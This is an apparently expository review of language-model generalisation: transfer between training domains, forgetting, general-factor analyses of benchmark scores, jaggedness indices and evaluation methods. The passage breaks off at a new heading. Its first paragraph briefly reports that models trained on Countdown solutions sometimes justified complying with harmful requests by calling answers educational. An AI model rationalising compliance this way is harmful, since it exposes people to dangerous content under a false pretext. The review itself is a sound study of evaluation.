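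Training on solutions to a number game also helped. Ren and colleagues used Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model's score in competition mathematics rose from 14.7% to 41.7%, and its programming score from 37.5% to 43.8%. They think it learned ways of working, such as checking a result and going back when an approach fails. Mathematics solutions without the long reasoning helped less with programming and science than Countdown did. Smaller models gained little and mostly copied the length of the reasoning. One drawback was that the trained models sometimes justified complying with harmful requests, for example by reasoning that an answer was for educational purposes.

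The amount of data also matters. A model in reinforcement learning typically makes several attempts at each problem, while a model that learns by imitation often sees only one solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared the two methods with more equal amounts of data. When imitation used one correct solution per mathematics problem, it did worse than reinforcement learning on twelve tests outside mathematics. It did almost as well with about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had produced. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts made it perform equally well, perhaps because many wrong solutions contain good steps.

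Training on a mixture of solutions, 90% from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a stronger model, did even better and beat reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that imitation can spread a skill widely. It doesn't show that developers could have skipped reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning had already improved the model that produced most of the data.

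Reinforcement learning still has some advantage over imitation in other experiments. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model learned to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Its accuracy on ordinary word problems fell from 83% to 82% with imitation but rose to 88% with reinforcement learning. Together, these studies suggest that the choice of method matters less than it seemed to in 2025, and that the length of training and the source and amount of data matter more.

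### What models forget

Reinforcement learning can cause forgetting too. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used 48,000 of the mathematics problems from the experiment by Huan and colleagues to train the same Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family. Mathematics scores mostly rose in both, but many other scores moved in opposite directions:

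| Test | Qwen before and after | Gemma before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

The Qwen model had only been pretrained, while the Gemma model had already been trained to follow instructions, so the Gemma model had less to gain from learning how to answer. The Qwen result on instructions conflicts with *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which found negligible forgetting on the same test in other Qwen-based models. Any rule about transfer based on one family of models is therefore unreliable.

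Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain these mixed results with a theory in which a model first picks a method and then carries it out. Practice changes how likely the model is to pick each method, and the change spreads to a new problem according to the overlap, c, between the features of the new problem and those of the practice problem. With a single practice problem, the rule is

new weight of a method = old probability × (change during practice)^c

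Suppose practice raises the probability of method 1 from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers that of method 2 from 0.8 to 0.2. This multiplies the first probability by 4 and the second by 1/4. On a new problem with an overlap of 0.5, the factors are 2 and 1/2. If both methods started at 0.5 there, their weights are now 1 and 0.25, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The model does better on the new problem if method 1 works there and much worse if only method 2 does. Similar features make a strong effect more likely, but they don't determine whether it is good or bad.

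The model's solutions fit this account. In 16 attempts at each of 240 questions, it used an average of 3.24 different methods per question before training and 2.66 after. On one programming question, the number of attempts using binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it, rose from 8 to all 16. About 13% of the trained model's attempts used a method absent from the original 16, though the untrained model might have produced some of these methods given more attempts. The theory also treats the features as fixed, whereas training a real network changes them.

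The order of training also matters. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. With mathematics first, its science score reached 40.8%, better than with science alone. They also trained a model on science, then mathematics, then knights and knaves puzzles. It scored only 63.8% on the puzzles, compared with 88.1% for a model trained on the puzzles alone. Forgetting can't explain that gap, because the puzzles came last, so the earlier training must have made them harder to learn.

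Mixing the three domains gave 95.4% on knights and knaves and 40.0% on science, but lowered the mathematics score by about two points. Cheng, Hao and colleagues likewise found that a mixture of all six of their domains matched or beat practice in a single domain, with little sign of interference. We would expect this from the two-parameter example. Narrow practice is riskier even within a domain. When they kept mainly the harder mathematics problems, the model's score in competition mathematics rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on a fairly easy programming test fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

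### A test far from text

Controlling a robot seems very different from writing text. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. A model practises each task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

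Astra may control robots well because skills it learned from text transferred, but OpenAI has not published what it trained Astra on, and the training might have included robot code, simulated robots or a great deal of three-dimensional design. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that the first version of Astra came with a jump in spatial reasoning. OpenAI showed it modelling a house and a car's transmission, and the following week an employee had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. Perhaps practice in 3D modelling improved its control of robots, or perhaps OpenAI trained it on both. Only OpenAI could test this, by training two otherwise identical copies of Astra, one with 3D modelling and one without.

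The score also depends on how much of the work the model does itself. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. Success at supervising shows that the model can plan and correct movements, but it doesn't show that the model has learned to walk. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* (2026) similarly reported that four general models were better than specialised robot systems at following instructions and understanding space, but all four were worse than a specialised system at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. In one trial, a general model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When told to hold the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands.

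Good behaviour may not carry over to robots either. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in everyday situations, first in writing and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The situations were chosen to expose failures, so we can't infer much from this rate about ordinary use. But a model can know not to give a toddler a knife and still do it because it has misread the scene.

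Astra's 61 successes are good evidence that it is competent well beyond text, but weak evidence of transfer, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how different the task was from what Astra was trained on.

### Do people generalise better?

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start Safe Superintelligence, said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, transcribed as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever was trying to explain why models did so well on difficult tests yet could introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

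Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, in which people solve set problems against the clock. One practises for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said that models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and generate extra ones. Like Karpathy, he suspected that developers also base training tasks on the tests they want their models to do well on. If a model trained this way generalises poorly, it will score well on those tests but give disappointing results in real work.

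The second student did well after 100 hours because of a talent they already had, which Sutskever called the "it" factor. The comparison therefore shows that learners differ, but not that extra practice makes anyone narrow. The first student, who is also human, did not gain general skill from 10,000 hours of practice.

Research on people suggests that limited transfer is normal. The psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed experiments on chess lessons, music lessons and memory training in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017). People improved at what they practised and often at very similar tasks. Benefits for distant skills, such as school mathematics, were small, and they almost disappeared when the comparison group also did something new and engaging. The Qwen model that got 24 points better at mathematics by practising knights-and-knaves puzzles improved far more than children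 who take chess lessons, but this comparison overstates the model's transfer. Much of its gain was probably mathematics it already knew but had not shown on the test before training, whereas children usually show what they can do from the start.

Sutskever's claim is better understood as a claim about how quickly and reliably people learn something new. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Moravec's point about evolution may explain some of that, but Sutskever pointed out that evolution can't have prepared anyone for mathematics or programming. Because people learn these from far fewer examples than models do, he concluded that people must have a better way of learning. This is compatible with Sala and Gobet's findings, since someone can learn both chess and algebra quickly without the chess helping with the algebra.

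Newer evidence counts against part of the claim. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that on 96% of the levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested, by writing down each game's rules in its own shorthand. At least in games like these, a model can now learn from less experience than most people need, though it had far more prior training than any person gets. The games don't test whether learning one game makes a model better at something else.

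## Do test scores show one general ability or many separate ones?

Transfer experiments are expensive because each comparison requires training new copies of a model. Test scores are a cheaper source of evidence. Developers and independent groups have run hundreds of language models on the same few dozen tests, and models that do well on one usually do well on the others. A single number per model can capture most of the differences between their scores. This suggests one general ability, but it is compatible with models being jagged, because the number describes how models differ from each other, while jaggedness is how a model's profile differs from the human pattern.

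### Correlations and the general factor

Suppose four models, A to D, score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a mathematics test and 20, 40, 80 and 60 on a programming test. The correlation between the tests measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they move exactly in step, 0 if there is no such tendency, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. Here it is 0.8, because the models are in the same order on both tests except that C and D are swapped.

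Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. In this example, the first component is the sum of the two scores, which is 40, 80, 140 and 140. It accounts for 90% of the variance, a standard measure of how spread out the scores are. The second component, which accounts for the other 10%, is the difference between the scores. That difference is zero for A and B and 20 points in opposite directions for C and D. When the first component is large and gives every test a positive weight, researchers call it a general factor. Many researchers instead use factor analysis, a similar method designed to exclude variation specific to a single test.

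If k tests all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.7, the first component explains 73% of the variance in scores. That share is 10% for ten unrelated tests but 50% for two, so it means little without the number of tests. Chance can also inflate the share when there are few models. Researchers check for this by shuffling the scores within each test, which removes any real relationship between tests, and measuring how large the first component still is.

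### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single general intelligence, g, underlay performance on all the tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the long argument that followed. The correlations themselves are very robust. The first component of the scores typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance between people, and g predicts educational attainment and job performance. The g scores from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95.

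The dispute is about whether g is a cause or only a summary. Spearman thought g was a kind of mental energy, and later psychologists suggested it was the speed of the brain or a particular network within it. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson objected that the correlations could arise without a single common cause if each test draws on many small abilities and the tests overlap. Suppose a mind has 100 independent abilities and each test draws equally on a random 50. Two tests will share about 25 abilities, and their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. The first component of ten such tests accounts for 55% of the variance, well within the range for human test scores, though probably no single ability is used in all ten.

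Another theory, mutualism, holds that improving one skill helps improve others. A child who reads well learns more history and ends up good at both. On either theory, g is a real statistical pattern and a useful predictor, but it isn't a single mental ability that makes people good at tests.

### The general factor in language models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 39 tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This score is a good guide to a model's results on any one of the tests, which it would not be if the tests had little in common. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the underlying data. The first component explains about half of the variance, much as it does in people's test scores. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, so no single kind of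 test dominates it.

The second component is about as large as chance alone could produce. It gives positive weights to tests of working as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

That component probably describes a temporary difference between developers. Claude is no longer weak at advanced mathematics, since Levent Alpöge found a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis with it in November 2026. *BenchScope* (2026) found that the meaning of such components shifts as new model families appear. On one programming test, only the first two components were the same across different subsets of models.

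In a separate analysis of 17 tests, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two programming tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. (A later paragraph on the same page swaps these two figures, presumably by mistake.) A model's score on one programming test therefore predicts its mathematics scores almost as well as it predicts its other programming scores. Some of these correlations are based on only five models.

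Other teams report an even stronger general factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten widely used tests. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% in another dataset. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79% across twelve tests and 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting.

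Whether one factor is enough depends on the standard used. In Zhu's data, only the first factor was larger than chance would produce. But Zhu also hid each of four tests of professional or agentic work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven tests. An average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, while three factors explained 81%. The average did better than the three factors when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, but those methods were less accurate overall.

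Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 tests, with more than three-quarters of the possible scores missing. They hid some of the known scores and tried to predict them. Summarizing the scores with two components worked best, and adding more made the predictions worse. Their final method had a median error of 4.6 points, and five well-chosen tests were enough to predict the rest of a model's published scores with a median error of 3.9 points. Half of the errors are larger than the median, though, and a large error may be a surprise that a user needs to know about.

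### Is the general factor shrinking?

Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For the 19 with complete results on five tests, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Krakauer then divided the models by release date and analysed each period separately on four tests: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
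|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% is the most striking result, but it has the weakest support because the last period has only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few for a significance test. Even with the eight models of the second period, shuffled scores produced a first component of 61% or more one time in twenty, and with four models they would do so more often. The 64% is therefore compatible with a general factor as strong as before and with no general factor at all.

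The middle two periods make a better comparison. With a fifth test, of graduate-level science, and seven models in each period, the share fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers adopted different designs and trained some models specifically for code. Krakauer argues that general improvement over time can't explain it, because the models within a period are nearly the same age. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months and the later one six. Scores on competition mathematics were rising by about 34 points a year, so a shared upward trend had about twice as long to inflate the earlier period's correlations.

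Krakauer also removed the first component, after which seven of the ten correlations among the five tests were negative. Krakauer interprets these as trade-offs between skills, but most of the negative correlation follows arithmetically from the removal. If you subtract the average of two scores from each of them, one remainder is always the exact opposite of the other. With five equally weighted tests, the remainders have to correlate at about −0.25 on average, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. It is more informative that competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. This suggests some real structure below the general factor, but it isn't evidence that improving at one skill makes a model worse at another.

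### One ability, or many that rise together

Epoch AI offers a "deep" and a "contingent" explanation for the general factor in models. On the deep explanation, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves performance on all the tasks. On the contingent explanation, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities, so developers work on all of them.

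The history of AI has examples of both. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. But early large language models beat specialised programs at many language tasks after learning only to predict web text.

Epoch AI regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models of the time did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' spending on specialised training data also supports this explanation, since a laboratory that could raise every skill at once would have little reason to buy a copy of DoorDash for its models to practise on. But neither piece of evidence is strong. Practice on the copy might also improve a model's general ability to use software. Claude's later success in mathematics fits both explanations, because it could have come from a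 rise in the underlying ability or from extra work by Anthropic.

A larger dataset suggests that test scores reflect both a general ability and separate ones. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 open models on six tests. A general factor plus a separate factor for each test described the results better than most alternatives tried. The general factor rose reliably with the number of parameters. The factor specific to following instructions hardly depended on size, but it was much higher in models tuned to follow instructions. Those models also seemed to do worse on the factor specific to a test of reasoning about stories. Developers therefore appear able to change some skills separately, though the study compared existing models, which may differ in other ways too.

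### Why correlations can't decide between them

Release dates alone can produce a general factor. Suppose that release date accounts for half of the variance on each of two tests, because later models do better on both, and that nothing else connects them. The tests will still correlate at 0.5. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variance on individual tests. Epoch AI points out that the range of dates matters too. One of its tests covers models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, whose order can vary much more from test to test.

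Researchers can remove the trend by comparing each model with others of its age. When Krakauer did this, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu used a slightly different measure and found a fall from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few models the true change could be zero. A general factor seems to survive the adjustment. This doesn't settle whether there is one general ability, because the adjustment also removes real progress. If developers had spent five years steadily raising one underlying ability, removing the trend would hide much of the evidence for it.

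Model size raises the same problem. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks. The largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and it partly tracked the number of parameters. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. This could be because larger models have more of a single ability, or because larger networks have room for more separate skills, just as the larger models trained by Gu and colleagues had room for both web text and biographies. Kearns makes no causal claim from these data.

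Scores on different skills can also correlate because some developers have more money or better data. Most developers train on much of the same web text, so one that uses more of it, or cleans it better, will improve on everything the text covers. Developers also know which tests the public will compare them on, and richer developers can train more for all of them, including mathematics, coding and science tests. The scores will then correlate strongly across developers even if training for one test doesn't improve scores on the others.

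*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that score correlations can't reveal an ability that no test measures, or one that hardly varies between models. If every model were very bad at judging when a project is finished, a test of that skill would contribute almost nothing to any component, however much the skill mattered to users. Tests chosen because current models do badly on them may also give an unrepresentative sample of skills.

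Adding an unusual test can show how much the general factor leaves out. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a classic intelligence test that involves finding the missing picture in a grid of patterns. The models' scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with their averages on standard tests. With only ten models, the true correlation could well be 0.6, so the result doesn't prove that visual reasoning is a separate ability, but it does show that the 75% figure describes the ten tests in the analysis and may not extend to other kinds of task.

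### How jagged models can have correlated scores

Suppose that models A to D also take a test of visual puzzles, and that a typical adult takes all three tests.

| Test-taker | Mathematics | Programming | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Model B | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Model C | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Model D | 80 | 60 | 15 |
| Typical adult | 30 | 10 | 95 |

Among the four models, visual puzzle scores correlate perfectly with programming scores and at 0.8 with mathematics scores. The first component accounts for 91% of the variance, so the models seem to differ mainly in overall strength. But B, C and D all beat the adult at mathematics and programming and do terribly on the puzzles.

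Correlations don't show this because they depend only on how far each model's score is from the models' average on the same test. If every model gained 70 points on the puzzles, the correlations wouldn't change, but most of the gap with the adult would disappear. But including the adult as a fifth test-taker lowers the correlation between mathematics and puzzles from 0.8 to −0.26.

A single underlying ability wouldn't prevent jaggedness either. In the table, programming scores are always four times puzzle scores. One ability could produce this pattern if each increase in it added four points to programming for every point it added to puzzles. The models would then improve at everything together but stay far from the human pattern for a long time.

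Real scores show the same effect. At the end of August 2026, a research group extended Epoch's index by adding people as test-takers, in nine levels from the average person to committees of experts. The group could not put people and models on one scale, because most people get nearly full marks on certain abstract puzzles but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. It therefore used four scales, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-and-answer tests. The best models beat every human level in science and roughly matched skilled generalists at agentic work. On abstract puzzles, they were probably ahead of the average person but behind experts.

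The details of this index are uncertain. Only 6% of the table was filled in, and without extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, repeated runs of the analysis gave different sets of scales. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten final runs gave different human levels, and in those runs the best models were still behind the average person at abstract puzzles. The choice of four scales is therefore tentative, but it is much clearer that more than one is needed, because the raw scores of people and models show opposite patterns.

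The format of a test can also affect models and people in opposite ways. Haznitrama and colleagues found that models did better on the text version of the pattern puzzles than on the picture version. People average about 81% on the picture version, but the nine people who tried the multiple-choice text version averaged 43%. This difference would not show up in an analysis of model scores alone.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

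Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual skill that none of them has trained for, and checking whether their scores correlate with general capability. A strong correlation would be some evidence for a shared ability. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for a model. Larger and newer models might also do better on the test for several unrelated reasons.

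Kearns proposes interfering with the parts of a network that seem to support a skill. If switching off one part damaged mathematics, translation and planning equally, that would suggest that these skills rely on something in common. But the part might only be needed to read the question, just as a person who can't see the paper will fail every written test, however intelligent they are.

A developer could run a cleaner experiment by training many copies of one model. Some copies would get no extra training, and each of the others would get the same amount in one randomly chosen domain. All the copies would have the same size and earlier data and would be trained at the same time, so the usual explanations for a correlation would not apply. The developer would then test every copy in every domain, including some in which no copy had extra training.

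Among the existing models A to D, an extra 10 points in mathematics goes with an extra 8 in programming, on average. Mathematics training that adds 10 points to the mathematics score should therefore add about 8 to the programming score if one ability is behind both, and roughly nothing if the skills are separate. The small transfer experiments with Qwen models gave results between these two predictions, but some of the gains probably came from skills the models had already learned in pretraining.

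To deal with that, the developer would have to vary pretraining as well, for instance by removing nearly all chess from the data of some copies and measuring how many games each copy needs to learn to play well. If, among the copies that had seen almost no chess, those with better general training learned it much faster, that would be strong evidence of a shared ability to learn. The answer would probably differ between pairs of skills. An extra 10 points in mathematics might bring 6 in physics and 1 in judging when a story is too long. Developers would then need a table of how far each skill carries over to the others, because "one ability or many" would be the wrong question.

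## How should an uneven system be evaluated?

A high score on one test supports conclusions about another task only to the extent that the two abilities are correlated. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. At that correlation, knowing a model's score on one test reduces the typical error in guessing its score on the other by only about a third, since √(1 − 0.73²) is 0.68. This estimate applies only to models and tests like the ones Epoch AI studied, and most jobs aren't much like a test.

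Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that top its capabilities index. The index ranks models against each other, so the best may still not be good enough for a particular job.

The overall score on a single test can also hide a lot of variation. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer et al., 2026) cites an earlier analysis of a mathematics test on which the overall score was 54%, but scores on individual topics ranged from 27% to 74%. A user who only had problems from the weakest topic would see half the success rate that the overall score suggests.

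### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues propose measuring unevenness directly. An evaluator chooses a set of tasks and a group of people, then works out how many standard deviations the model's score lies above or below the human average on each task. (The standard deviation measures how spread out the people's scores are.) Results beyond a limit C, such as 3, count as C, so that one wildly superhuman result doesn't swamp the rest:

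z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ))

Here x is the model's score, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the human scores. The z′ values for all the tasks make up the jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of those values:

J = √( Σ(z′ᵢ − z̄′)² / N )

where N is the number of tasks and z̄′ is the average of the z′ values. (This is not the J of Shu and Wei's theory.)

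Their worked example compares two Google models on AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics contest, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

| Model and test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
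| Gemini 3 Pro, puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 75% | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's two values average 0.49, and each lies 1.50 from that average, so J is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's values average 1.38, and its J is 0.91. On these two tests, the newer model is stronger on average and less jagged.

Morris and colleagues give these numbers only to illustrate the method, and two tasks can't characterise a model. With two tasks, J is half the gap between the results. More tasks help only if they are well chosen. If an evaluator gave Gemini 2.5 Pro nine mathematics tests and one puzzle test, and it did as well on all nine as on AIME, its J would be 0.90. It would then look about as smooth as Gemini 3 Pro, even though the model hadn't changed.

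The tests' maximum scores also affect J. A model that answered every question correctly would get 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 on the puzzles, so its J would be 0.47. It would count as somewhat jagged because people's scores are more spread out, relative to the room above the average, on the puzzles than in mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain at most another 0.51 in mathematics but 2.59 on the puzzles, so almost any successor that improved a lot would have a lower J.

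Changing C has a similar effect. If C were 2 instead of 3, Gemini 3 Pro's J would fall to 0.76, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's would stay at 1.50. Morris and colleagues suggest tying the limit to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of human performance, which means a C of about 2.3 or 3.1. That makes the choice less arbitrary, but a model 4 standard deviations above the human mean at one task and 40 above at another would still get the same value for both. This is acceptable in a measure of how closely a model resembles people, but it would be a bad way to monitor a dangerous skill already far beyond human level.

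The worked example also uses two groups of people, experts for the mathematics and the general public for the puzzles. Suppose ordinary adults would average 1 on AIME with a standard deviation of 1 (I have invented both figures). Both models would then reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and their indices would rise to 2.01 and 1.26. Part of any J calculated from mixed groups therefore reflects the difference between the groups.

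Even with perfect data, a model that was superb at mathematics and poor at puzzles would get the same J as one with the opposite profile. And a standard deviation makes sense as a measure of spread only if one unit means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has this property. For both reasons, the profile is more useful than J, since a reader can at least see the results behind it.

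Evaluators also tend to build profiles from existing tests, which follow researchers' interests. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) sorted 15,934 conference papers on language models into 14 domains of ability. Reasoning and the understanding of meaning each appeared in more than a fifth of the papers, while six domains appeared in fewer than 2% each. Coverage within domains was also narrow. In ten of the 14, a single subskill appeared in at least 90% of the domain's papers.

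### Rating what a task demands

A test score depends on what the model can do and on what the questions require. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, separate the two with a method called ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels). It uses 18 scales, which cover abilities such as attention, comprehension and reasoning, as well as knowledge of different sciences. Experts helped write the criteria for each scale.

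Evaluators first rate every test question on every scale. A question about a drug dose, for example, might require a lot of medical knowledge and a little arithmetic. Next, they run the model on thousands of questions and work out how often it succeeds at each level of each scale. If it gets 90% right at level 2 of a scale, 50% at level 3 and 10% at level 4, level 3 is roughly its limit. The results for all 18 scales form the model's profile. To predict whether the model will get a new question right, the evaluators compare its profile with the question's ratings.

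The ADeLe Team tested this method on 15 models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1. It measured accuracy as the chance that the method gives a higher probability of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks, and from 0.73 to 0.85 on tasks the method had not seen before. The average drop was only about 0.03.

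That small drop is the best argument for ADeLe, because the main problem in evaluating a jagged model is predicting its performance on untested tasks from its results on tested ones. But the predictions are far from perfect. For o1 on unfamiliar tasks, the method ranked about one pair in five in the wrong order. The measure also checks only the ranking, so a method could score well on it and still greatly overestimate the model's chance of success on every question.

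The ratings can also show what a test measures. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 tests demanded with those their designers said they measured. The best match was SciBench, a test of science problems. Of the abilities it claimed to measure or did measure, 40% were in both groups. Nine of the tests, including one called simply "Reasoning" and one based on the American law school admission test, had no overlap. It is therefore worth checking what the questions behind a profile's "reasoning" bar require.

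ADeLe fixes its scales in advance, so it can also record an ability that all models have or all models lack, which a factor analysis would miss. The fixed scales also mean that a model's level doesn't change when someone releases a new competitor.

But the method assumes that a model that can handle demanding questions can also handle easier ones. Bhatia's puzzle model solved almost every well-scrambled board but failed on boards that were one move from finished. People would presumably rate the nearly finished boards lowest on almost every scale, so the method would predict success. Its good results show that such reversals were too rare in its tests to ruin the predictions, but a user could still run into one. The team also acknowledges that the first version dates from March 2025 and that models have become much more powerful since. If a model gets nearly everything right at the test's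 highest level, the method can't find the model's limit without harder questions.

### Looking for gaps inside the model

ADeLe starts from experts' ideas about which abilities matter, while Bohacek and colleagues start from the model's internal features. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal state into thousands of features, each tending to respond to one concept. An automatic method then labels each feature, for example as "Iteration or traversal through sequences in programming".

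For each test question, they record how active each concept is while the model reads it. A concept's score on a test is the model's average result, with more weight on the questions where the concept is more active:

score = Σ(result × activation) / Σ(activation)

Suppose a concept has an activation of 4 on a question the model gets wrong, 1 on a question it gets right, and 0 on all the others. Its score is 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2. The method averages these scores over all the tests and also adds up the activations to find concepts that the tests hardly cover.

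The main demonstration used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with ten tests and more than 45,000 concepts. The tests covered some concepts far more than others. One of the ten best-covered concepts was discussion of English Premier League football, "especially about Manchester teams". About 1% of the concepts (314) were missing from all ten tests, including explaining the assistant's limitations, explaining why it needs more information, and complying with regulations. A developer could easily overlook weaknesses there, because they wouldn't lower any score. In a separate analysis of SWE-Bench, a widely used programming test, compilation and computer security were among the least covered concepts.

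The model scored best on concepts about programming and promising to help. It scored worst on some concepts about refusing requests politely and keeping professional boundaries, and on cooking times, palindromes and the addition sign. Some of these match weaknesses other researchers had already found, which Bohacek and colleagues take as evidence that the method works.

I would be careful with the weak concepts. A low score means that the model did badly on questions where the feature was active, not necessarily that it is bad at what the label describes. The ten tests mostly cover facts, mathematics, reasoning and bias, so the low score for polite refusal isn't based on how the model refuses requests. The difficulty of the questions also affects the scores, as the paper acknowledges. If the feature for the addition sign is most active in the hardest mathematics questions, it will get a low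 score even if the model adds perfectly. One of the weakest concepts was adjusting the contrast of images, although this model can't process images. The feature was responding to text about photo editing.

The scores are stable. When the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the questions, a concept's performance score had a standard deviation of only 0.014. Features from a different model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, produced similar broad themes, though the individual concepts didn't match one to one. The method can't find gaps in anything the model has no feature for, and these may include the model's most serious gaps. It is best used to suggest what to test next. For example, an evaluator who sees a low score for polite refusal can write requests the model should refuse and check how it responds.

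### How long a task can be

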